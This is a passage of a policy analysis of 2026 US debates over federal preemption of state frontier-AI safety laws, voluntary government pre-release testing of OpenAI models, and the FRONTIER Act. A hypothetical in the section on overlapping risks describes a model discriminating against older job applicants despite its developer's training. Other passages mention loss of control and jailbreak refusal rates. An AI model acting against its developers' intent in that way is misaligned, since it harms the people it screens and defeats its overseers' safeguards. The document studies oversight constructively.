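3. Congress adds what the states lack, above all a formal testing role for CAISI. OpenAI calls the state rules a foundation for the federal law, "not its endpoint".
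4. "With this comprehensive federal framework in place", Congress preempts state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks".

States could still legislate on youth protection, electricity and the environment, and AI education and literacy. OpenAI gives these only as examples. It doesn't mention discrimination or copyright, but state laws on those subjects would presumably still be allowed too, because they deal with other risks.

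In this plan, companies get relief from state law only in exchange for federal duties that go further.

### What the White House would displace

Trump signed the earlier order on 11 December 2025, and its text is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't repeal state laws by order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

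- The Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list would lose part of their federal broadband money. Agencies must also consider withholding other grants unless a state agrees not to enforce its law.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
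- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

In the order, Trump also told his advisers to draft a national law. The draft could not propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on a state's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the draft law, so they don't stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law.

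Agencies were slow to carry out most of the order. On 22 June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, wrote that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The Commerce Department's list was more than three months late, and the FCC's deadline had not begun to run because it starts when that list is published. The delay matters because the FCC's standard was the one part of the order that might have given AI developers a federal reporting duty. The FTC proposed its statement in July. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), developers could face legal trouble if they change a model's answers to satisfy a state law without clearly disclosing it. This poses little threat to the three frontier safety laws, which don't tell developers what their models must say. The order also didn't deter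 the states, which were passing more AI laws six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The December order singled out only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). But New York's RAISE Act, one of the three laws OpenAI wants to build on, was also a target. In February, two House Republicans asked the Commerce Department to put it on the "onerous" list, S&P Global Market Intelligence reports. Hayden (2026) writes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the administration itself has cited RAISE as an example of a dangerous "woke" state law.

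The draft law became a short list of recommendations, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 20 March. It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under it, states could not:

- regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon";
- unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be legal without it;
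- penalize developers when someone else breaks the law with their models.

States would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers.

The ban on regulating development would probably displace all three frontier safety laws, since they regulate how developers assess, document and secure their models. The White House proposes little to replace them. It does want federal duties for AI services that minors are likely to use, including age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm. On frontier risk, it would place no duties on developers and asks only that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand the most capable models and plan for any dangers, in consultation with developers.

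The White House also opposes any "new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". OpenAI's version of CAISI might avoid this objection, because the center already exists and could only make recommendations about a model. Its power to write standards for private assessors would come closer to rulemaking.

By 8 June, less than a week after OpenAI posted its blueprint, the White House was negotiating with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to preempt some state AI laws in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which deals with deepfakes, Axios reported. According to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026), the block on state laws would last three years. Blackburn's support was valuable because she had led the opposition to an earlier ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in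 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Her office said that the new package was not "blanket" preemption. None of the three measures deals with cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

OpenAI and the White House agree that frontier developers should follow one national rule, but they disagree about what companies should accept in return. For example, OpenAI's plan would replace New York's duty to report critical safety incidents with a federal reporting duty, while the White House's March recommendations would remove New York's duty without replacing it.

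OpenAI and the White House also disagree about timing. OpenAI would leave state laws in force until the federal framework is in place. The December order tells officials to "check the most onerous and excessive laws" until a national standard exists, so states could lose those laws before Congress has passed anything.

### The case for a single standard

The December order argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". This is a reasonable objection to a law like Colorado's, which applies to companies that merely use AI. It is a weaker objection to the frontier safety laws, which place their heaviest duties on large developers that have the resources to send the same incident report to three states.

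If the states have already reached "a meaningful consensus", as OpenAI argues, a developer can comply with all three states' laws by doing much the same work, and preemption would save it little. Preemption would mostly help by preventing future differences, since New York's new AI office could add its own rules and a fourth state might pass a quite different law.

A better reason for a national rule is that the main dangers are national. A model released in California is available in Ohio the same day, so California's legislature in effect makes rules for people who can't vote for it. States also lack the federal government's classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* adds that a single standard would help the United States compete with China.

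In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer points out that Congress has overridden state rules before, on aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety. He also cites Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who asked Congress to preempt AI laws like his own state's.

OpenAI's plan resembles federal aviation safety law, which protects passengers by requiring airliners to have a federal safety certificate, even though states don't inspect their designs. The White House's March plan resembles what Congress did in 1978, when it let airlines set their own fares, barred states from regulating them, and largely left fares to the market. The safety law is the better comparison because the state AI laws in question are about preventing mass casualties.

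### What the states would give up

Mowshowitz takes OpenAI's offer seriously and thinks that, with good details, it could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" for people worried about catastrophe, but he has doubts about enforcement. He considers million-dollar fines far too small, suspects that even billion-dollar fines wouldn't be enough by themselves, and wants the government to be able to force a company to comply. The Trump administration would also be responsible for enforcing a federal law, and it might not do so or might target only companies it dislikes. From 2027, three state attorneys general will be able to act independently of one another, whereas after preemption a single decision in Washington could end enforcement everywhere.

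Mowshowitz also expects Congress to weaken rules that the states have already weakened, and to treat the problem as solved once it has passed a law. He worries most that Congress might preempt every state law on frontier risk and then never act again. In that case, states could still pass other AI laws, including bad ones, but not the laws that matter most for safety.

Congress's record partly supports this. In mid-September 2026, members still had no consensus and Trump remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a modest one on electricity costs. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*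 (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) suggests that could bring a federal standard. But even if Congress passes one, it may not update the law as quickly as models change.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, likes much of the blueprint but is extremely wary of preemption, according to Mowshowitz. Calvin doesn't want to give up reverse federalism. OpenAI praises this process and says the states produced the common rules that Congress should now adopt, but the states couldn't produce the next set once Congress preempted their laws. For example, if labs started running thousands of AI researchers with little supervision in 2029 and the federal law didn't cover this, California could not pass a rule for other states to copy.

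Mowshowitz suggests that Congress displace only the state rules that closely match federal ones, such as those on audits and safety frameworks, and leave states free to regulate the rest of frontier risk. This would address most of Calvin's concern, but companies would lose some of the certainty they want from a federal law.

### Whether there would be a gap

Khan raises the main practical objection, which is that Congress can preempt state laws quickly but the federal system will take years to build. State laws could be gone before the federal rules work. She also notes that the blueprint describes preemption in much more detail than the measurements and institutions meant to justify it.

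OpenAI's phrase "in place" is ambiguous. A framework could be in place when the president signs the law, or only once CAISI has enough staff to run the compulsory tests, which could be years later.

If state laws ended before the federal system was ready, the loss to the public would depend on the duty. No state law requires a government test, so a slow start at CAISI wouldn't remove any existing test. Congress could also copy the states' rules on safety frameworks, model reports and whistleblowers into the federal law and have them take effect immediately. But the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so early preemption could cancel them before the first one. Enforcement could lapse too, because OpenAI doesn't name the federal office that would investigate violations and seek fines.

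The gap could leave labs with no duty to report safety incidents for years. Suppose a federal law takes effect on 1 March 2027 and preempts state laws at once, but leaves the details of reporting to a future agency rule. If a lab discovers a critical safety incident that June, it doesn't have to tell anyone, although the state laws would have required it to tell all three states within 15 days. CISA still hadn't finished its cyber reporting rule by November 2026. If the agency took as long as CISA had spent by then, the gap would last until October 2031.

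Khan's objection is therefore sound, but it applies more to how the law is drafted than to OpenAI's plan. Congress can prevent most of the gap by writing the duties into the law. The March recommendations have a worse problem because they would remove the state duties and include no federal ones for developers.

### Three ways to protect against a gap

**Congress could delay preemption until the federal system is running.** This option is closest to OpenAI's own sequence. Congress could apply that sequence to the whole system, keeping every state law in force until CAISI was running compulsory tests. Companies that wanted a single rule would have a reason to lobby for CAISI's funding, but they might have to follow both state and federal rules for years.

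Congress could instead replace state requirements one at a time. State reporting rules would end when a federal office started accepting reports, and Illinois's audit requirement would end when federal audits began. California and New York already allow something like this for incident reports. But companies would soon have most of the relief they wanted and might lose interest in CAISI. To prevent that, Congress could let states pass their own testing laws until CAISI's tests became compulsory.

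**Preemption could expire.** The House draft of a federal AI law would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* explains that the bill's sponsors hoped a shorter freeze, paired with transparency rules and audits, would be easier to pass than the failed ten-year ban. An expiry date forces Congress to return to the subject, which helps with Mowshowitz's worry but doesn't prevent a gap at the start. In the example above, states could act again in March 2030, after three years without incident reports.

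**Federal rules could be a minimum.** States could add stricter ones, and Congress would displace a state law only if it conflicted with federal law. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Blackburn's own draft bill from March would preempt conflicting state laws. There would be no gap, and Calvin's fourth or fifth state could keep experimenting. But OpenAI would not get its "single national framework", because New York could demand a report within 24 hours where federal law allowed 72.

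| | Gap at the start? | One national rule? | If Congress never acts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent preemption on signing | Yes, unless federal duties start the same day | Yes | States stay shut out |
| Preemption as each federal duty starts | No | Yes, but gradually | States keep the duties that have no working federal version |
| Three-year freeze | Yes, for up to three years | For three years | States can act again |
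| Federal minimum | No | No | States can keep adding rules |

Starting preemption separately for each duty is the best of these options if the aim is to get a single rule without losing protection during the transition. It would not stop the federal rules from becoming outdated, so Congress could also add an expiry date, perhaps five years after each federal duty begins.

### The same risks or different ones

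Even with good timing, courts would have to decide which state laws "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". SB 53 clearly does, but two other state laws would be harder to classify.

Colorado's SB24-205 requires developers and users of AI systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the law, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The Justice Department joined the case and argued that the law itself compels discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

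Suppose an employer uses a frontier model to rank job applicants, and the model marks down older people even though its developer trained it not to. OpenAI's list of five dangers includes misalignment but not discrimination. The model is doing something its developer didn't intend, so the developer could argue that Colorado is regulating the same risk. A court would have to decide whether "risk" means a type of model failure or a type of harm to people. The developer would probably lose, because the blueprint focuses on severe risks such as mass-casualty attacks. The developer would have a better chance if Congress copied the word "misalignment" into the law without saying how severe the result must be.

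Under the White House's March recommendations, states could not regulate AI development, so Colorado's duties on developers would probably be preempted. It is less clear whether its duties on employers would survive. Hiring is legal without AI, but discriminatory hiring isn't, so a court would have to decide whether Colorado's precautions "unduly burden" lawful hiring.

California requires companies that make generative AI to disclose information about their training data. xAI has challenged this law too, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The disclosures might help an artist find out whether a company had used their pictures. They might also show people assessing biological risk that a model was trained on thousands of papers about dangerous viruses.

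The words "seek to" suggest that a court should look at the law's purpose, so California's law would probably survive. If the court looked at the law's effects instead, a developer could argue that the state was regulating biological risk through disclosure. OpenAI also wants companies to be able to redact trade secrets from their federal safety reports. If California made them publish the same information, a court might find that the state law conflicted with the federal one, even if the two dealt with different risks. The case would be easier under the March recommendations. Choosing training data is part of developing a model, so the law would probably be struck down.

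Congress could avoid many of these disputes by listing the state requirements it overrides, such as safety frameworks, incident reports and audits for frontier developers. Colorado's and California's laws would then clearly remain in force, and a company that wanted to override either one would have to ask Congress to add it to the list.

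## How voluntary testing worked in practice after June 2026

OpenAI's plan needed an act of Congress, but Trump's officials could start voluntary testing at once. Their first big case was OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, which was ready about five weeks before the agencies' deadline for the testing framework.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman discussed it at the White House in early June, when he was also promoting the blueprint. On 24 June he spoke about it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios.

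By the next day, the White House's national cyber director's office and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source said officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

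OpenAI's tests partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the most powerful version, performed about as well as an early version of Mythos on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while using about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and built parts of an attack but did not complete one on its own. OpenAI therefore rated it below "critical", the level at which its internal rules require stronger safeguards.

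OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but it agreed to the request and gave the model to about 20 companies instead. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock platform was one way to access it, and that Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. In public, OpenAI used milder wording, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Its executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House approved customers, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, a news article reposted on a University of Georgia site. Companies that wanted access therefore had no published criteria to meet.

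Altman began his post announcing the limited preview with "Bad news", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. It said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability".

CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. Officials relied on CAISI even though Trump's June order gives it no role. OpenAI extended the preview to more customers abroad and released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

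Those 13 days may have made the model safer, but there is little public evidence either way. In an interview on the day of the release, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He didn't specify any of the changes OpenAI had made. OpenAI's blueprint would have required the company to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

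### The deadlines of July and August

The order gave the Treasury until 2 July to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House unveiled it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It may still have started on time, because The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating. According to CyberScoop, the White House told reporters that the clearinghouse was receiving reports of flaws and deciding which to patch first. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the Treasury runs it with CISA and the defense department, and that companies take part voluntarily.

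The classified benchmark and the voluntary framework were due on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official's quoted statement doesn't mention the benchmark.

The White House published neither the benchmark nor the framework. The order classifies only the benchmark, but the same official argued that being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor reported that officials had told companies they would hold a public event about the framework later in August. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still not public, and Conner said the same on 13 October.

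It is also unclear which companies joined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies were also at the briefing on 4 August, according to Forlini. Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. But the White House announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company can also accept a procedure in principle without promising to submit its next model. Companies' actions are better evidence of who joined. Besides OpenAI, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reports.

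Some terms of the framework leaked. Axios reported that during a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees, though it could mean government employees. If Nolan is right, the review would reduce the risk from how a lab uses a powerful model before releasing it, which release tests usually miss. It would also slow research at OpenAI, where agents now do much of the work, by limiting use of the company's best model for 30 days.

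Axios also reports that various officials would conduct the reviews, with no single office in charge. CAISI could take part, as it did for GPT-5.6, but nothing public guarantees it a place. CAISI kept testing after the June instruction to stop publishing reports. Its results went through internal government channels instead, according to Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*. So in the GPT-5.6 case CAISI did roughly the job OpenAI wanted for it, but without a statute, a guaranteed role in the next review or permission to publish its findings.

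### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the company's next major model, Astra, "critical" for cyber capabilities, the first model to reach that level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. In a test led by human experts, it also used previously unknown flaws to build a complete attack on a well-protected browser, which Sol had failed to do. Opening a single web file let the attack run commands on the computer.

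On 2 September, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He called it a "productive process". In July he had predicted that the next review would be "much smoother", and it appeared to be. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations on 3 September and promised access for paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days", according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Only a small group of testers got its most advanced cyber capabilities at first.

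This looks a lot like the head start for trusted partners in the June order. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got Astra first so that they could address vulnerabilities. But OpenAI presents the limits as its own decision. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests from users trying to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's launch-day *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the government's review.

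Astra was probably the first OpenAI model to go through the finished framework, so the lack of detail is frustrating. Altman didn't disclose which officials tested it, how long they took or whether they asked for changes. The officials may have found nothing to add to OpenAI's safeguards, or they may have shaped the release in private. His confirmation also doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out later in the fall. Because the scheme is voluntary and its text is private, the public may learn of a review only if the company or an official mentions it.

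### Whether a voluntary request can bind

OpenAI and the White House disagree about what ended the limits on GPT-5.6. Smillie reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from US government leadership. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was right about the law. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't have required a permit without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block such a requirement. But courts have little to block when officials only make a request. OpenAI wanted to launch on 26 June, officials asked it not to, and it waited 13 days until they were satisfied. During that time, the request had much the same effect as an approval requirement.

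The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the limited preview, argues that the June order had created an involuntary licensing system, and cites the treatment of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable as proof. The Center for American Progress, which is usually on the other side of politics, reaches a similar view. Both argue persuasively that the government has this power, but less convincingly that the power comes from the order. The controls on Fable rested on export law, which the Commerce Department could have used without the June order, and the request about GPT-5.6 came before the framework existed.

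| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government used | Export controls | A request | A voluntary review |
| Could the company lawfully refuse? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on access | Anthropic disabled both models for less than three weeks | The public got the model 13 days late | OpenAI attributes the limits to its own safety rules |
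| What the company changed | It added cyber safeguards | "Many changes", none of them specified | OpenAI links no change to the review |

A company can have reasons to agree to voluntary testing even when it may lawfully refuse. The clearest is the government's power to control exports, which the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic two weeks before OpenAI's limited preview began. The Center for American Progress considers it certain that OpenAI took note. The department lifted the controls after weeks of talks in which Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

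The inference that OpenAI was threatened is reasonable, but nobody has produced evidence of a threat. According to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI distinguished the two cases by describing its own as voluntary, though it had reason to say so whether or not it felt threatened.

Federal contracts may also put pressure on OpenAI to accept testing, though this is unproven. Semafor reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos on the day OpenAI released Astra. This shows that the administration is willing to cut off a leading lab and keep it cut off, but that dispute began over military use, not testing. No company is known to have lost a contract because it declined a pre-release review.

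The evidence on public criticism is weaker still. In June, Ropes & Gray warned that companies that stayed out might face informal pressure and damage to their reputations, especially once their competitors had joined. Altman's "of course" fits that prediction, since it suggests that refusing would have looked odd. According to Nolan, smaller labs and makers of open models also worry that customers will prefer closed models they see as approved by the government, though nobody has yet measured lost sales.

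A simpler explanation for OpenAI's behavior is that it had little to lose by cooperating. It wanted a quick public launch, officials supported one as long as further testing raised no concerns, and a fight could have taken longer than two weeks. A company refusing a request, or officials wanting to hold back a model for six months, would better test whether the scheme is binding. No such case is on record for OpenAI.

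### What the framework settled

Before the framework existed, companies complained that they didn't know which models the government would test or who would test them. Altman told CNBC in July that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", Smillie reports. The GPT-5.6 review was fairly quick, but whether it was understandable and fair is harder to judge because so much is still secret.

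The August briefing settled some practical points. Sources told Axios that companies with less advanced systems will probably be exempt, as open models are. Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more relevant, since a model can change a lot late in training. But a company will learn about a serious problem only after it has set a launch date.

The exemption for open models may not last. Officials told companies at the same briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

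The briefing did not clarify the threshold or name the reviewers. In the GPT-5.6 case, two White House offices made the request, two Cabinet secretaries negotiated, and CAISI did the testing, although the order has the director of the NSA decide which models count. A company preparing its first submission would have trouble knowing whom to contact or whose objection would matter most.

In July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, including a plan that Bessent had helped develop, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). An independent regulator would have given companies more certainty about the process. The framework that emerged two weeks later reportedly relies on a mixture of officials instead.

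It was also unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The choice matters commercially as well as for security, because partners can use a powerful model before their competitors. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical political example, in which the administration secretly grants the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denies it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have no easy way to find out because the list of partners and the criteria are both private.

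## What OpenAI asked of Congress afterwards and what Congress did

While Trump's officials were negotiating reviews with the labs in private, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, two days after the date on OpenAI's blueprint. On 23 July they introduced a rewritten part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would impose most of the duties OpenAI had proposed for frontier companies. The bill leaves out the compulsory government test at the center of the blueprint, but it would let the Commerce Secretary stop a release, a power OpenAI had not wanted CAISI to have.

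### The June draft

The sponsors of the Great American AI Act published it as a 269-page discussion draft to collect comments. Its heaviest duties would fall on developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, the same threshold as in the state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would have to publish a safety framework and could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

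Large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that these audits would be twice a year, whereas OpenAI had asked for one a year.

The draft offered much of what OpenAI wanted for CAISI itself. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office describes a permanent center with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary, authority to pay technical experts more than the ordinary federal scale, and $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. That is more than the $84 million a year IFP thought a fully equipped center would cost, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate law. The summary lists evaluating AI systems among CAISI's tasks, but not a compulsory test of each top model before release.

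The draft would also protect whistleblowers. It would extend the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information through fiscal 2035, which would give the labs part of the antitrust protection they wanted. Companies would have to report when AI was a "substantial factor" in mass layoffs, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The blueprint had no similar requirement.

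Preemption was the most disputed part of the draft, which would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. This is broader than OpenAI's request, which covered only frontier safety. A document from Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would displace California's law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. It described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", because state attorneys general could enforce the new federal duties. Roll Call points out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The federal government could also freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

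Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules a limit on state legislation instead of a minimum standard. His group was already running advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it protected people too little to justify displacing state laws. He cited state laws on child safety and consumer protection, but the draft would have left many of those in place because they deal with how companies offer AI to the public. Carson's objection is harder to answer, because states could not have responded to a new danger in model development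 until the three years were up.

### OpenAI's cautious July

OpenAI didn't press its June demands very hard in the following weeks. The blueprint had asked for mandatory vetting once CAISI was ready. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, Altman said in Washington in July that it was important for the government to be able to test models with new levels of capability, but he did not commit to supporting mandatory vetting.

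On 15 July, in OpenAI's post on state and federal action, Lehane called the Obernolte-Trahan draft "a productive step forward" with many provisions "worthy of support", but he did not endorse it. He asked Congress to consider carefully what role CAISI should play "at the center of testing". He was firmer with the states, writing that they should keep to safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, avoid "policy creep", and leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have access to classified systems.

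### What the FRONTIER Act requires

Eight days later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced their new bill, H.R. 9925. Three of the six were Republicans and three were Democrats. The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) grow with the size of the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the time of release. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
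- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the government. Every three months, it must send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, a developer must also retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months.

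The spending test would cover companies that the states' revenue test excludes. For example, California would exempt a new lab that has spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years and earned $60 million in revenue from fines and from the state's heaviest duties. The FRONTIER Act would require the same lab to have a framework and an audit.

The bill also addresses the main weakness of the state laws, which let each company write its own safety framework. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the yearly outside auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework, while the licensed outside verifier judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough.

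"Good enough" means that a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to the point where the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A verifier would therefore have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of an epidemic. If the promised benefits were large enough, a model could pass with a risk that many people would find unacceptable.

Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed willful misconduct. But they could still lose their licenses for failing to spot serious problems.

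The bill's incident-reporting rules are stronger than the states'. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, alluded to that case in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

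| | OpenAI's blueprint | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main federal office | CAISI, which also tests models before release | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Outside checks on large developers | Yearly audit and periodic assessments | Licensed verifier, twice a year | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
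| State laws displaced | Those on the same frontier risks, once the federal framework is in place | Those on model development, for three years | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date |

The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, and it has no program for measuring recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI had called an urgent priority. Congress could still write CAISI into law through a separate bill. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within 60 days of becoming law.

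Dropping the whistleblower rules is harder to explain. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, calls them the best-designed part of the June draft because they covered the whole industry and employees could not sign them away. Under the new bill, an engineer could confidentially report an incident to the Under Secretary but would have no new federal protection against being fired for it. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive, because the bill preempts state duties only on disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

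The new office may also be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues this, and the bill's text supports it. The bill mentions the Under Secretary in a definition but gives the office no staffing plan and no budget like the one the June draft gave CAISI. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. As training methods improve, developers will need less computing power to build a dangerous model, so a fixed or rising threshold could miss more of them. Kestrel, the hypothetical hacking model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, would fall outside the bill, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

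### When state duties would end

The sponsors narrowed preemption considerably between June and July. California could keep its training data law, except perhaps where a disclosure concerned catastrophic risk. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the three frontier safety laws as the targets of the new clause. The clause bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", so a state might argue that obligations under a law already in force aren't new.

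Preemption would apparently begin when the president signed the bill, which sets no later date for it. Reports on new models would also be due from the start, but several other federal duties would begin later. If Trump signed on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until 28 August to open a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The largest developers would have at least a year after the first suitable verifier got its license, so their deadline could fall in 2029.

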